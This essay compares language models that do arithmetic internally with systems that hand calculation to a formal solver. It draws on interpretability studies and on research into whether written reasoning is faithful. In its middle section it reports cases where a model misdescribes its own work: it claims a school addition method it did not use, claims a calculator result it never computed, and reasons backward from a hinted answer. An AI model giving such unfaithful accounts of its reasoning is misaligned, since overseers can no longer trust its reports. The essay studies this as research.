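Calculation inside a model seems quite different from calculation in an interpreter. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates that the sum is near 92, while another uses the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that it ends in 5, and the two results combine to give 95.

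When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, its reply described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. They found no sign of that method in the activity they traced. The model had learned to add separately from learning to explain addition, so its explanation was not evidence of how it had calculated the answer.

The model also uses this mechanism when it isn't given a sum. In an academic citation, it predicted that volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared in 1995, partly by adding the 6 in 36 to the final 9 of the year just before the journal began. When the researchers replaced the internal feature for "6 plus 9" with the one for "9 plus 9", the model predicted 1998 instead.

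*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) identifies separate circuits for different digit positions in language models, and notes that there is still no unified account of how these models do basic arithmetic. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports that models good at arithmetic divide the work clearly between attention, which passes information along, and the other main part of each layer, which combines it. Models that struggle with arithmetic show no such division.

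An engineer with an undivided model may need research into its internals to explain a wrong sum. With a split system, the engineer can look up the interpreter's rules for addition, which a correct interpreter applies to every pair of numbers. Methods for studying a model's internals are also far from routine. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying results for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They traced a simplified copy of the model, then checked their findings by changing activity in the original.

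### Written reasoning compared with a formal expression

An undivided model can produce a readable record too, by writing out its reasoning. The same study gives three examples of how such a record can relate to the calculation behind it:

| What the model had to work out | What it wrote | What the researchers traced |
|---|---|---|
| The square root of 0.64 | 0.8 | It took the square root of 64 |
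| The cosine of 23,423 | A result "from a calculator" | No calculation; it had no calculator and apparently guessed |
| The same cosine, with a hint that the final answer was 4 | 0.8, which it then multiplied by 5 | It divided the hinted answer by 5 to get 0.8 |

A reader who saw only the text could not tell the third case from a real calculation. The researchers could expose it by changing the hint, because the model then wrote steps that led to the new number. With the square root, the model reached the right answer whatever the hint was.

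Written reasoning isn't always so misleading. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research showing that written reasoning tends to be faithful when a model can't get the answer without it, as was evidently the case for Llama on the longer GSM8K calculations. It also cites evidence that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. A reader can't easily tell from the steps which of these is happening.

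A person can read both kinds of record, but only a formal expression determines the answer, and only when the solver computes it. If a program just prints an answer the model had already worked out, the model's reasoning could show this, provided the engineer can see it. *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* left out Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini because outside users can see at most a summary of their reasoning.

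### Where the trail ends

The log of a split system can show that the language component wrote `37 + 30 + 11`, but not why. The component may have added every number in the text, reacted to the word "altogether", or treated pumpkins as a kind of watermelon.

Changing the question can narrow the possibilities. If the component leaves out the number of visitors to the farm but still includes the number of pumpkins, it isn't adding every number. If it still includes the pumpkins after "altogether" is removed, that word isn't the cause. But as with changing the numbers, more than one rule may fit the results.

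The reasoning a model writes before its program doesn't necessarily explain a mistake. In *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, 84 programs searched independently after the model had reached a wrong answer, and 37 of them printed the same wrong answer. Most likely, one misreading affected both the reasoning and the program. An engineer could find the misreading in the program without learning why the model made it.

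To go further, the engineer has to look inside the language component with the same methods that an undivided model requires, because the component is a language model too. The split removes only the last stage of its work. In Qu and Gomes's terms, a solver replaces the calculation, while the model still interprets the story, chooses the operations and puts in the numbers.

Researchers have begun to study the internals of models that write formal expressions. *TinySQL* (2025) studies small models that turn questions into SQL. Early layers identify what the user wants, middle layers identify which tables and columns the question refers to, and later layers assemble the query. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) looks for internal signals that a program is wrong. Its best signals detected incorrect code fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.821,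 but were poor at identifying correct code, with a score of 0.504. Such a signal might help an engineer choose which programs to read first, but its absence would be no reason to trust a program.

A formal expression probably makes this internal work easier. In `37 + 30 + 11`, the mistake enters at the token `30`, so the engineer knows where to start patching. In a page of written reasoning, the decision to count the pumpkins could come at any point, or before the first word. *TinySQL* uses SQL partly because its structure makes it easier to study than ordinary text.

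Patching also requires access to the model's activations, which a company that rents a closed model normally lacks, whether or not it splits the system.

### The case for each design

The best argument for the split is that someone else can check the result. A tax office that receives a program can read its formula, run it again and test it on new values, without needing access to the model or having to trust its explanation. The program's arithmetic is also exact for numbers of any practical size. These benefits remain even where the split no longer improves accuracy, as in the 2026 comparison of written reasoning and code on changed school problems.

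Split systems need a formal language that can express the question and a solver that can handle it. The four solvers Xu and colleagues used cover neither probability nor logic about events over time. A developer can add solvers for these, but no solver can decide whether a landlord gave "reasonable notice" until someone defines the phrase. *Lie to Me* (2026) similarly says that translating open-ended reasoning into symbols isn't feasible.

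An undivided model can use context that nobody has formalized. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a description of a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, abdominal pain and a headache, and asked which other symptom to check. The model suggested visual disturbances. It had activated features for preeclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy condition not mentioned in the prompt. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model suggested asking about reduced appetite instead. They present this as a single textbook case, and it doesn't show that the model is safe to use for diagnosis. But a split system's solver would have needed explicit rules connecting all these symptoms to reach the same suggestion.

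Context also helps a model recover from a poor first reading, which may partly explain the accuracy gap in the contract study. Cao and colleagues measured how much performance drops without the context. One model reduced each story to an abstract mathematical problem, and a second model solved that problem without seeing the story.

| Who reduced the story | Accuracy with Qwen3-8B solving | Accuracy with Qwen3-14B solving |
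|---|---|---|
| Nobody; the solving model read the story | 53.9% | 57.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 48.9% | 51.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 53.4% | 56.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained for the task | 20.8% | 21.8% |
| Qwen3-14B, trained for the task | 22.3% | 24.6% |

Dividing the work lowered accuracy in every case, and training the first model lowered it much further. Since the second stage was another language model, the experiment had the drawbacks of a split without the exact calculation that a solver provides. It still shows the harm a bad hand-off can do, because the second model did not have the story to check when the first one left something out.

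A developer can reduce this loss by giving the model the original text again after the solver runs. The model may then detect that the result doesn't fit the question and correct the expression. But it can also override a correct result, so the developer would need to log each change and repeat the replaced-result test.
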